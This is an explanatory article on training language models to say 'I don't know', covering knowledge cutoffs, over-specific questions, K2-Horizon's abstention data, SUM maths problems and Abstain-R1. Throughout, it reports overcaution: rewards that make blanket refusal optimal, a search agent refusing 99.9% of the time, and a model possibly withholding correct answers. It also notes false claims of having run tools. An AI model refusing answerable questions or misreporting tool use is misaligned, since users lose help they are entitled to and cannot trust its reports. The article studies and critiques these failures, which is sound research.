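The amount and order of the abstention data also mattered. Raising its share from 10% to 50% increased the abstention rate by nearly 53%, while accuracy on the covered events fell by 6.2%. The model abstained on 2.86% of the unanswerable questions when the researchers alternated between the event pairs and the general pairs at every training step, and on 82.86% when they alternated in longer blocks. They suggest that mixing at every step diluted the abstention data.

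### How well models place events in time

If a model can already recognize which dates lie beyond its training data, a modest number of examples could teach it to abstain on all of them. When prompted for the president of Russia in 2080, the base version of Llama 3 names Sergei Ivanov, while the instruction-tuned version responds "I don't know". If the prompt implies that the text comes from a system that doesn't make things up, the base model can produce "I don't know" for 2080 and still give an answer for 2018. This suggests that the base model already represents 2080 as far in the future and that post-training teaches it to use this information. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few prompts to one model, and 2080 is much easier to recognize as beyond the training data than last month is.

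*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. On direct questions, such as who the US president was, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When asked to define words, such as "TikTok" as of 2010, they moved towards the older meaning about 70% of the time.

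The success rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because answering 2021 requires knowing about the pandemic. Models trained to reason before answering did better on these questions: DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the results by having the model first restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date. They tested this on 900 historical events, with cutoffs zero to nine years before each, and Llama 3.3 70B's average success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. But simply telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its rate of correct answers on indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts from after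 the cutoff.

Ding and colleagues also found fewer leaks when the prompt explicitly restricted the information the model could use than when it said "Assume today is", and fewer when the restriction came before the question. GPT-5.4 leaked 49.6% of dates when the cutoff was one day before the event and 7.19% when it was 30 days before.

These tasks are harder than respecting a real cutoff because the model has to suppress facts it knows, but easier in that the prompt supplies the date. A model often doesn't know its own cutoff, as Grok-4's incorrect answer shows. Developers should therefore state the cutoff in the instructions they place before each conversation, or at least in the target responses, instead of expecting the model to infer it.

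When a cutoff is in place, the historical test also accepts only "No" as the correct answer to whether an event "ever occurred". That answer would be wrong for a model with a real cutoff, which should say "I have no record of it".

### When the labels expire

Suppose the developer in the earlier example retrains the model with text up to December 2026. Examples about events between February and December 2026 may now have answers in the training data. The developer should store the answer's date with each example and discard examples whose answers date from before the new T plus its margin.

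Questions about the distant future stay unanswerable for longer, but not forever. An invented earthquake in Japan in 2032 could match a real one once that year arrives. Zheng and colleagues designed their timeline so that a program can move its dates forward.

Old labels may already have affected some models. GPT-OSS-120B outputs September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, possibly because its developers reused post-training data from an earlier model. Web pages about earlier models could have the same effect. Pęzik and colleagues also consider overly cautious training and poor self-assessment as explanations.

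An "unknown" label stops being correct once the model can find the answer by searching, but a model trained to abstain may still do so when the answer is in its prompt. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, models that received the new facts in their prompts still abstained on 44.13% of questions about the consequences of events. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, since the facts did not state the consequences outright. Even so, the training set should include questions about recent events with a search result attached and a target response that uses it.

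The most serious risk is that a model learns to deny real events. In January 2026, ChatGPT wrongly told Wired that Nicolás Maduro had not been captured. There is no evidence that abstention training caused this error, but training targets that deny invented events could encourage it.

A model may also become too cautious about events it does know. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 46.8% of questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, all before its declared cutoff. If each refusal scored zero, its average of 0.93 out of 2 across all questions implies an average of about 1.75 on the 53.2% it answered. The same calculation for earlier events also gives 1.75, so the model was just as accurate when it answered but answered less often. It could have been abstaining appropriately because its training data contained less about those years, or it could have been withholding some correct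 answers. Testing which explanation is right would require making the model guess on the questions it refused.

GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, answered 68% of the questions about events after September 2023, with an average score of only 0.28 on those answers. Training on post-cutoff events would probably help such a model, as long as the target responses leave open whether the event happened, for example by adding that it may be too recent for the training data.

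## Questions too specific to answer from memory

An over-specific query is a meaningful question about a real subject that asks for more detail than anyone recorded, or than a model is likely to retain. An example is "What did Isaac Newton eat for supper on 9 March 1692?" Newton is famous and died centuries before any model's knowledge cutoff, but probably nobody wrote down what he ate that evening. Developers can make such questions by taking an ordinary fact and asking for a finer date, place or quantity. The label "unknown" is only probably correct, because a record may exist and the model may have learned it.

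| Question | Is there a record? | How the label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What did Isaac Newton eat for supper on 9 March 1692? | Almost certainly not | A letter or diary mentions the meal |
| Exactly how many calories are in a supermarket's own-brand granola bar? | Yes, on the packet | Many web pages repeat the figure |
| When is a particular stranger's birthday? | Yes, in official registers and perhaps an obituary | The model memorised the obituary |

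A label like the one on the Newton question could be wrong for Samuel Pepys. His diary, which is online in full, lists the dishes at his dinner on 4 April 1663, including rabbit, carp and lobster. A program that paired famous people with random dates might label a question about that dinner "unknown", although a large model could well answer it. The program might also pick a date after the person's death, and the question would then have a known answer, which is that the person ate nothing.

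Most models should know that a standard American can of Coca-Cola has 140 calories, because so many pages repeat it. But the calorie count of an own-brand bar may appear on only one product page and change with the recipe.

"I don't know" is a suitable target for all three questions in the table, but "Nobody knows" fits only the Newton question, since the manufacturer knows the calories and the stranger knows the birthday.

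### Why facts seen once predict errors

Kalai and colleagues derive the link between a base model's errors and the birthdays that appear only once in its training text from a theorem about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. They treat the training text as a list of questions with answers. The argument goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses facts about who ate what, when, where and why.

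The key quantity is the singleton rate. For birthdays, it is the number of people whose birthday the training text gives exactly once, divided by the total number of birthday statements, including repeats. If someone removes one statement at random before training, the singleton rate is the chance that it was the only mention of that birthday, so that the model never sees the date. The rate therefore also estimates the chance that a new question, drawn in the same way as the training statements, is about a birthday the text never gives. A model can only guess at that date, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

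The model may have memorised the facts that appeared once, so the predicted errors don't have to be about them. They are used only to estimate how many other facts are missing.

For birthdays, the theorem puts a lower limit on a base model's error rate, err, that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364, and it equals the difference between their combined share of the model's output and their combined share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

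Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are the only mention of that birthday, so sr is 20%. The second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 must answer at least 18.0% of the questions wrong. A companion result shows that some calibrated model could keep its errors to 20.1%, so this lower bound is close to the lowest achievable error rate. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

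Under the theorem, a model can still avoid hallucination after post-training. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its output no longer resembles the training text. Abstention training is meant to move the model away from the pretraining distribution only where it would otherwise guess.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation on very simple models that predict each item in a sequence from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, such as an actor, a director and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The smaller rise in hallucination doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration rose too.

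Small T5 and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on synthetic biographies also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training raised miscalibration and cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, hallucinations fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. These results support the theory's account of why models guess, but they don't show that abstention training works, because none of the models was trained to abstain.

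The theory fits birthdays better than calorie counts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory's estimate relies on a regularity assumption, which is that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. A model with no data on a particular granola bar can still work out that 190 calories is more plausible than 1,900. If an estimate would satisfy the user, "probably around 200, but check the packet" is a better training target than "I don't know".

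### When detail makes a question harder

Asking for a more precise answer can only lower the chance that a model gets it right. A model that gives the right full date of a battle has also given the right year. If it recalls the year 90% of the time, the month in 60% of those cases, and the day in 50% of cases where it has both, it gives the full date correctly 27% of the time. Fine detail is also rarer in the training text. Many documents give the Louvre's yearly visitor numbers, but hardly any give hourly ones.

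The grading rules in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, include examples of how an answer's precision affects its grade. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, but "25" is only partially correct. Another asks which version of the software library NumPy introduced a feature. The reference answer is "1.5.0", and "1.5" counts as incorrect. These examples don't measure how quickly recall falls as questions get more specific.

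Adding detail that identifies the subject can make a question answerable from memory. A draft question in AA-Omniscience was, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" Nobody could answer this without the document containing the example. In the revised version, the question is which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop, and a programmer can answer that from general knowledge.

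Another draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The revision specifies a Privy Council case from 2020. Identifying detail like this removes the ambiguity, but it helps only if the model knows the subject it identifies. A model that knows only the famous nineteenth-century case on remoteness could have answered the draft but would fail the revision.

A detail in the question can also reveal the answer. The Louvre normally closes on Tuesdays, so if a program generates a question about how many visitors entered between 2 and 3 p.m. on 17 March 1987, a Tuesday, the answer is zero. A builder can catch such questions by checking generated dates against opening days, lifespans and similar facts.

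### How K2-Horizon's developers made their abstention data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pipeline that finds over-specific questions in real documents. K2-Horizon is a family of six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Collect passages.** The developers gather text from openly licensed public sources in many fields, including web pages, structured records and sections of regulations. They remove short and duplicate passages and store each remaining one with its source, licence and date.
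2. **Write questions.** A language model writes six questions per passage, each with a short answer and a supporting quotation. Filters reject questions that are malformed, give away the answer or rely on unstated context, including any that mention "the passage". The model may rewrite a rejected question twice. Further checks confirm that the passage supports the answer.
3. **Review the answers.** A language model reads each question with its answer, evidence and source details. If the answer depends on a particular source, such as a product's calorie count, or on an unstated date, such as a current statistic, the pipeline replaces it with the label IDK. General facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. The dataset also stores the original answer to every IDK question.
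4. **Generate responses.** A model responds to each question four times, using the instructions from AA-Omniscience, which state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The developers keep fully correct answers and abstentions, and discard incorrect and partially correct answers.

Jackson and colleagues instead deleted similar questions, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because they wanted to test knowledge of a subject rather than of one source. Such questions are useful for abstention training because they look ordinary and have real answers that a model is unlikely to recall.

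However, the IDK label covers both ambiguous questions and questions whose answers the model doesn't know. "How many calories are in this brand's granola bar?" may have several correct answers, one for each recipe or country, so the best response might be to ask which version the user means. If the question specifies the version, it has one answer, which the model probably doesn't know. Using one label for both trains the model to say "I don't know" in either case, although only the second is a gap in knowledge.

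### Why the review can mislabel questions

The reviewing model labels each question without checking whether the model the developers will train can answer it. It could mark a question about the calories in a can of Coca-Cola as IDK because the answer depends on a product, even though that model can give the figure. A question about a clearly dated fact from an obscure regulation keeps its answer, even if the fact wasn't in that model's earlier training data.

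Keeping both correct answers and abstentions in step 4 partly fixes this problem. Suppose the responding model answers the regulation question correctly once, gives two wrong answers and abstains once. The training data then contains one correct answer and one abstention, which represents partial knowledge better than a single label would. For IDK questions, this works only if the developers compare responses with the stored original answers. If they compare them with the IDK label instead, they will discard a correct answer about Coca-Cola as an error. The report doesn't make clear which they do.

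The selection also keeps every abstention, so it doesn't filter out excessive caution. If a model knows an answer but declines in two of its four responses, both refusals become training data. The responses indicate only what the model that wrote them knows, and the report doesn't name that model in its account of the abstention data. If it was larger than the one being trained, some of the "known" answers would teach the smaller model to guess.

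### The expert trained by reinforcement learning

The developers of the largest K2-Horizon model used RL to train five experts, each a copy of the model specialised in one area, and then merged their weights. One expert learned both instruction following and abstention. Half of its 15,000 prompts tested factual recall, and half of those, about 3,750, called for abstention. Some of these came from the pipeline and the rest from NVIDIA's QA Abstention dataset, which covers health, software engineering and law.

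| Type of question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| IDK | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a question is certainly answerable, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%. But the model isn't given the label. If there is a 20% chance that the label is IDK, abstaining earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 on average. Answering earns 0.8 times the chance of being right if the question is answerable, so it is better than abstaining only when that chance exceeds 50%. Half of the factual questions are IDK, so a model that couldn't distinguish them from the answerable ones would do best by always abstaining. That would earn 0.625 on average, while answering could earn at most 0.5.

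The reward therefore encourages the model to learn which kinds of question are labelled IDK, whether or not it can answer them. This makes labelling errors more harmful than in step 4. A correct answer to a mislabelled question gets no reward, so RL directly trains over-refusal.

The RL algorithm compares eight responses to each question and discards the group if all eight earn the same reward. The model therefore learns nothing from an answerable question if all eight of its answers are wrong, although that is when it most needs to learn to abstain. If seven responses are wrong and one is an abstention, the algorithm reinforces the abstention as strongly as it would a lone correct answer, whatever the size of the abstention reward, because it divides the rewards by their spread.

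A fixed reward for abstaining can be risky even when it is small. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 led a search agent trained by RL from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. K2-Horizon's expert, by contrast, still guessed most of the time.

### What the K2-Horizon results show

The developers tested the 375-billion-parameter model on AA-Omniscience at several stages. The non-hallucination score covers the questions that the model did not answer fully correctly, and is the percentage of these on which it abstained or was partially correct. The last column gives wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the other two columns.

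| Stage | Correct | Non-hallucination | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 23.5% | 15.1% | 65 |
| Instruction-following and abstention expert | 23.8% | 20.8% | 60 |
| Five experts merged | 24.5% | 34.9% | 49 |
| After final SFT | 23.0% | 74.7% | 19 |

The final model gives 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the merged one, and only 1.5 fewer correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 42.7% correctly but had a non-hallucination score of 7.4%, which implies about 53 wrong answers per 100. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, as the benchmark's main index does, gives K2-Horizon a score of about 4 and Luna about −10.

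Training the abstention expert removed only about 5 wrong answers per 100, while merging removed another 11 and the final SFT removed 30. Two medium-sized K2-Horizon models reached non-hallucination scores of 69.2% and 69.7% after SFT without any RL.

It is also unclear how much the pipeline's questions contributed to the SFT. The SFT data came from a subset of the pipelines, but the report doesn't specify whether that subset included the abstention pipeline. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the SFT data, so K2-Horizon may have learned caution by imitating them. Training the same model with and without the abstention data would show how much that data matters.

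The test also resembles the training. The pipeline generated responses with AA-Omniscience's instructions, and NVIDIA's dataset covers three of the benchmark's six domains. The model may abstain less often when it isn't told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

### Checking each question against the model

Because the pipeline stores the original answers, its developers could test the IDK labels by repeated sampling. They would ask the model being trained each IDK question about ten times, tell it to give its best guess, and compare the guesses with the stored answer. Allowing abstentions would hide what the model can recall. I would treat the results as follows:

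| The model's ten guesses | What to do with the question |
|---|---|
| Mostly wrong and different from one another | Keep the abstention |
| Mostly correct | Restore the answer and add the date or version to the question |
| Consistent, but different from the stored answer | Check whether the guess fits another date or version |
| Occasionally correct | Leave the question out, or use it only in preference pairs |

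For about 3,750 questions, this would require 37,500 short responses, which take little compute compared with training the model. Lucky guesses are a particular risk with calorie questions because American food labels round most calorie counts to the nearest 10, so a sensible guess for a snack will often match the label.

When nobody recorded a detail, such as what Newton ate for supper on a given night, there is no stored answer to compare with the model's. The model can still be asked the same question ten times. Ten different guesses would support labeling the question "unknown". If the guesses are all the same, that is a reason to search for a source, although the model could also be repeating a default guess, such as bread and cheese.

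## Problems with needed information removed

An "unknown" label is more certain for a maths problem than for a question about what Newton ate on a given evening, because a record of the meal might exist, whereas everything needed to solve a maths problem is normally in its text. The developer takes a solvable problem, deletes or spoils something the solution depends on, and labels the result "unknown". The developer also keeps the original problem and its answer as the answerable counterpart. The two versions may differ by only a few words, so a model can't tell them apart by topic or style.

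The approach began in reading comprehension. SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) mixes questions that a passage answers with similar-looking questions that it doesn't. A language model may still be able to answer the second kind from its training. If a passage about the Eiffel Tower leaves out its height, for example, the model can probably recall the figure, so the target should be "The passage doesn't give the height" instead of "I don't know". Maths problems about made-up people avoid this complication because the model has no facts about those people to recall.

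### One missing number, twelve answers

*When Not to Answer* (2024) includes a problem about Paige, who had 43 maths problems and 12 science problems for homework and finished 44 of them at school. The question is how many maths problems she still had to do.

She finished 44 of her 55 problems, so 11 were left, but the text doesn't include how many of those were maths problems. There are 12 possible answers, from 0, if she finished all 43 maths problems and one science problem, to 11, if she finished 32 maths problems and all 12 science problems. GPT-4 answered 11, which is correct only if she had finished her science homework, and nothing in the text supports that.

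A good target would be "She had 11 problems left, but the text doesn't say how many were maths". A bare "I don't know" would leave out the number of problems left, which can be determined from the text.

### When a deletion makes the label correct

Here, an answer is consistent if it agrees with everything left in the text and with the model's world knowledge. A solvable problem has exactly one consistent answer. An edited problem is unanswerable if it has more than one, as when a condition is missing, or none, as when two conditions contradict each other.

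Some deletions still leave exactly one possible answer. If the homework problem had stated that Paige had 55 problems, 43 in maths and 12 in science, the 12 could be deleted and still be recovered as 55 − 43. The model may also know the missing value. A problem about a train between two unnamed towns needs the distance, but if the towns are London and Edinburgh, the model can supply a good estimate. Sometimes the value doesn't matter. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so a question about that remainder can be answered without knowing which odd number was squared.

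A developer can test a deletion by filling the gap with two different values that fit the rest of the text and solving the problem both times. Differing answers prove that the "unknown" label is correct. Contradictions are harder to check because the developer has to show that no answer works.

People can check whether simple arithmetic problems are answerable. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) describes UMWP, a set of 2,600 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable problems. Two annotators edited problems from four existing sets, and an edited problem needed three "unanswerable" annotations to be accepted. The benchmark in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) stores each faulty problem with the original problem and its answer, the type of fault, and an explanation. A developer who kept the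 same records would have an answerable counterpart for each faulty problem and the facts needed to write a target response that explains the fault.

### Synthetic Unanswerable Math

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, automated the editing and applied it to much harder problems. They started with DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 problems drawn largely from maths competitions, and prompted OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to make them unanswerable. The result is Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). It uses five kinds of edit, adapted from UMWP:

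| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deletion | Removes an essential condition | Consecutive numbers on a blackboard no longer have to start from 1 |
| Ambiguous key information | Makes a condition vague | The numbers 1 to 2015 become "some positive integers" |
| Unrealistic conditions | Makes the conditions conflict with logic | A list that starts P(1), P(4) ends at P(3n − 1), which steps of three can't reach |
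| Unrelated objects | Asks about something the problem doesn't contain | A problem about a clock at 2:15 asks for "the previous angle" |
| Question deletion | Keeps the facts and removes the question | Nothing is left to solve |

o3-mini chose the edit that suited each problem. It could also decline to edit one, since some changes would be too easy to spot, such as setting the clock to 25:15.

The blackboard problem shows how a sound deletion works. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. Without the starting number, four sets fit:

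| Numbers on the board | Erased number | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 | 2,408 ÷ 68 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 | 1,806 ÷ 51 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 | 1,204 ÷ 34 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 | 602 ÷ 17 |

A model trained by ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with SUM correctly answered "I don't know", but in its reasoning it claimed that infinitely many combinations would work, when only four do. The reward depended only on the final phrase, so the error in the reasoning did not reduce it.

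The vague version of the 2015 problem is also sound. It asks for the average of the smallest members of all 1,000-element subsets, then for the sum of that average's numerator and denominator. The answer depends on the starting set. It is 431 for the numbers 1 to 2015 and 2 for the numbers 1 to 1000.

Other examples are weaker. "The previous angle" could mean the angle just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees at 2:15. A user who typed the wrong end point in the P(1), P(4) list would probably want the model to correct it and solve the problem. If the question itself is missing, the natural response is to ask what the user wants to know.

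Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples to compare o3-mini with GPT-4o as editors. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct and 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which suggests that even experts find it hard to tell whether an altered competition problem still has a solution. An edit could fail by leaving the problem solvable or by breaking it too obviously. Only the first kind of failure makes the label wrong, so the share of wrong labels in the training data is probably below 13%, but not negligible. People verified the labels of all 246 test problems.

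### How ordinary RL removed refusals

Shi and colleagues trained four small models with RL on DeepScaleR. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The training data contained only solvable problems, so that reply never earned a reward, while a guess occasionally did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of UMWP's unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other models also refused less.

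They then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. The reward was 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Each table cell gives the result of ordinary RL, then the result with SUM. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and AMC 2023 contains problems from a competition.

| Model | Refusals on SUM test | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on AMC 2023 |
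|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The AMC test has only 40 questions, so each drop amounts to a few questions at most, but all four models got worse. Making SUM 1% of the training problems had little effect on any model, and the smallest model didn't learn to refuse until the share reached 30%.

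The reward explains why larger shares of SUM problems lower accuracy on solvable problems more. As with K2-Horizon's reward, a model that can't tell which problems are unanswerable earns more on average by refusing when it is unlikely to solve the solvable ones. With a 10% share of SUM problems, refusing earns more if the model's chance of solving a solvable problem is below about 11%. With a 30% share, that threshold rises to about 43%, and with a 50% share, answering never earns more on average than refusing. In the experiments, a 50% share cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from about 36% to 25%.

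Training on SUM also raised refusals of SelfAware's unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Their maths results rule out a model that refuses everything, but the test left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every question outside maths would have scored just as well. The scoring also accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know." in the final answer box, so a model that explained in other words what information was missing got no credit. This may have lowered the scores from before SUM training.

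### Adding reasoning to the targets

A SUM problem comes with the label "I don't know" but no reasoning that leads to it. In RL, the model writes its own reasoning. In SFT, it would have only the label to copy, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, expected this to teach the shortcut of always responding "I don't know". They therefore produced reasoning for the SUM problems before using them as a baseline for their own method:

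1. They rewrote the prompts for 36,480 SUM problems to offer two ways of declining, "I don't know" for missing information and "False premise" for contradictions.
2. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, worked through each problem once.
3. They kept the 23,056 responses that ended in one of the two abstentions.
4. They added 56,780 worked solutions to solvable problems, often several for the same problem.
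5. They trained the smaller models with an ordinary maths prompt that didn't mention abstention, so that the models wouldn't learn to abstain only when a prompt allowed it.

Keeping only the responses in which the large model abstained also provides a second check on the labels. The model gave a definite answer to 20.9% of the problems, and another 15.8% of its responses ran out of space before reaching a valid answer. Some of the definite answers were probably guesses, while others may have been correct solutions to problems that o3-mini had failed to make unanswerable. The filter discards both, so it loses some good examples, perhaps the ones whose missing information is hardest to notice.

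After this SFT, the models went through RL on solvable maths problems only. Li and colleagues compared them with models trained by their own method, which first teaches a model to judge which of two attempts at a problem is more trustworthy. The abstention figures come from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 test sets on many subjects. These are the results for Qwen3 14B:

| Measure | SUM with reasoning | Pairwise training |
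|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 46.2% | 26.1% |
| Answerable questions correct | 76.7% | 85.2% |
| Answerable questions correct when the prompt offers abstention | 68.1% | 84.0% |
| Average accuracy on maths tests | 67.2% | 69.4% |

The losses were similar at 4 billion parameters. SUM training lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 10.8 points when the model was not given the option to abstain and by 16.0 points when it was.

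Li and colleagues conclude that the SUM baseline overfits abstention at the cost of usefulness. The published rates imply that about 47% of the benchmark's questions call for abstention, so the SUM model's abstention rate of 46.2% is not too high in itself, but many of its abstentions were on questions that didn't call for them. The pairwise model's abstentions were correct 92.5% of the time, but it failed to abstain on nearly half of the questions that called for it. The SUM model had the higher F1 score, which weighs both kinds of error. The researchers also rank the models by F1 multiplied by the square of accuracy on answerable questions, and this score favours the pairwise model, which abstains less often. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

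Compared with ordinary SFT and RL without any abstention data, training with SUM examples made little or no visible difference to maths scores. The 14B model averaged 67.2% either way, and the 4B model averaged 52.9% with SUM and 54.2% without it.

Another baseline checks its labels in a better way. It reuses 5,000 problems, half of them solvable and the rest with missing or contradictory information. A language model rewrote each problem, and a second model checked that each version with missing information had no unique solution. If a version failed this check, the first model could try again up to five times.

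When the prompt stopped offering abstention, the F1 score of the 4B model trained with RL on this data fell from 74.9 to 62.3. Li and colleagues argue from this drop that the training teaches abstention that depends largely on the prompt. But the abstention data is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the score of the ordinary model without that data fell slightly more, from 72.5 to 58.6.

### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

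Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) argue in *Abstain-R1* that training should reward the explanation as well as the abstention. In their example, x is positive, cos(arctan x) = x, and the question asks for x² + y. The equation determines x², but nothing defines y, so a model that responds "I don't know" because it can't work out x has abstained for the wrong reason.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages. The first was SFT on about 4,600 examples from several of AbstentionBench's test sets, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and general knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning and the target responses. For an unanswerable question, the target first abstains and then names the missing information or asks for it. The second stage was RL on SUM, with roughly 30% unanswerable and 70% solvable problems. Besides a point for the correct format, the rewards were:

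| Problem | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Solvable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Solvable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any other response | 0 |

Under this scheme, a model that can't solve a solvable problem loses a point for admitting it and loses nothing for guessing. If it has no chance of finding the answer and doesn't know whether one exists, abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing only if the problem is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 77% likely if the model's explanation is wrong. The reward therefore trains the model to detect faulty problems but not to admit that a valid problem is too hard for it, and may discourage that admission.

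The main test was Abstain-Test, about 2,900 questions from the same sources as the SFT data, plus SUM's test problems.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
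| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 refused more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and explained more of them correctly. But much of its gain over the original model may come from learning what kind of response the test required. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training.

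Liang and colleagues write that the gains don't come from sacrificing performance on answerable questions. Abstain-R1 answers more of these correctly than the original model, but the version trained without unanswerable questions scored another 10 points higher. The second comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the abstention data from that of the maths training.

The reward for explanations modestly raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused with a correct explanation, from 50.2% to 55.1%. Without the SFT stage, the share was only 8.5%, so most of the skill came from imitating DeepSeek-V3's explanations. One reason for the modest gain may be that the small model judging explanations during RL was strict. In a sample of 174 explanations for SUM problems, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 153, and the small judge rejected 94 of those. If o4-mini was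 right, most good explanations earned a reward of 0.3 instead of 1.

The researchers also chose the best SFT checkpoint by its score on the SUM part of Abstain-Test, which probably makes the results on that test a little optimistic.

This problem doesn't affect the two benchmarks kept out of training. On Abstain-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while refusals of answerable ones rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. The gain was uneven. Refusals rose from 35.8% to 60.6% on questions about well-known and obscure entities, but only from 39.7% to 45.5% on questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition. They fell from 15.0% to 14.6% on exam questions from MMLU, although the paper's discussion describes an increase.

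Refusals on SelfAware's unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the answerable questions were again not tested. The SFT data also included factual questions with no known answer, so the increase can't be attributed only to the maths problems with deleted conditions.

### Missing files, images and tools

The missing information can be a file, an image or a tool's output instead of part of the text. Someone may ask an assistant to summarise a report they forgot to attach, or ask for the output of a script when the assistant can't run code. To make training examples of this kind, a developer can take a task that the model completes correctly and remove the file, image or tool it needs. The original task becomes the answerable counterpart.

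Here too, the label is correct only if different versions of the missing input would lead to different answers. If the prompt asks how many amendments the attached US Bill of Rights contains, the model can answer "ten" without the attachment. If a user pastes in a script that adds 2 and 2 and asks the model to run it, the model can work out that the output is 4. It should still make clear that it hasn't run the script, because a claim to have used a tool can be false even when the answer is right.

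Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for such failures and described the tests in the model's 2026 system card, a report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, 500 prompts asked for tasks, such as running code or querying a database, that needed unavailable tools. Another 500 referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders.

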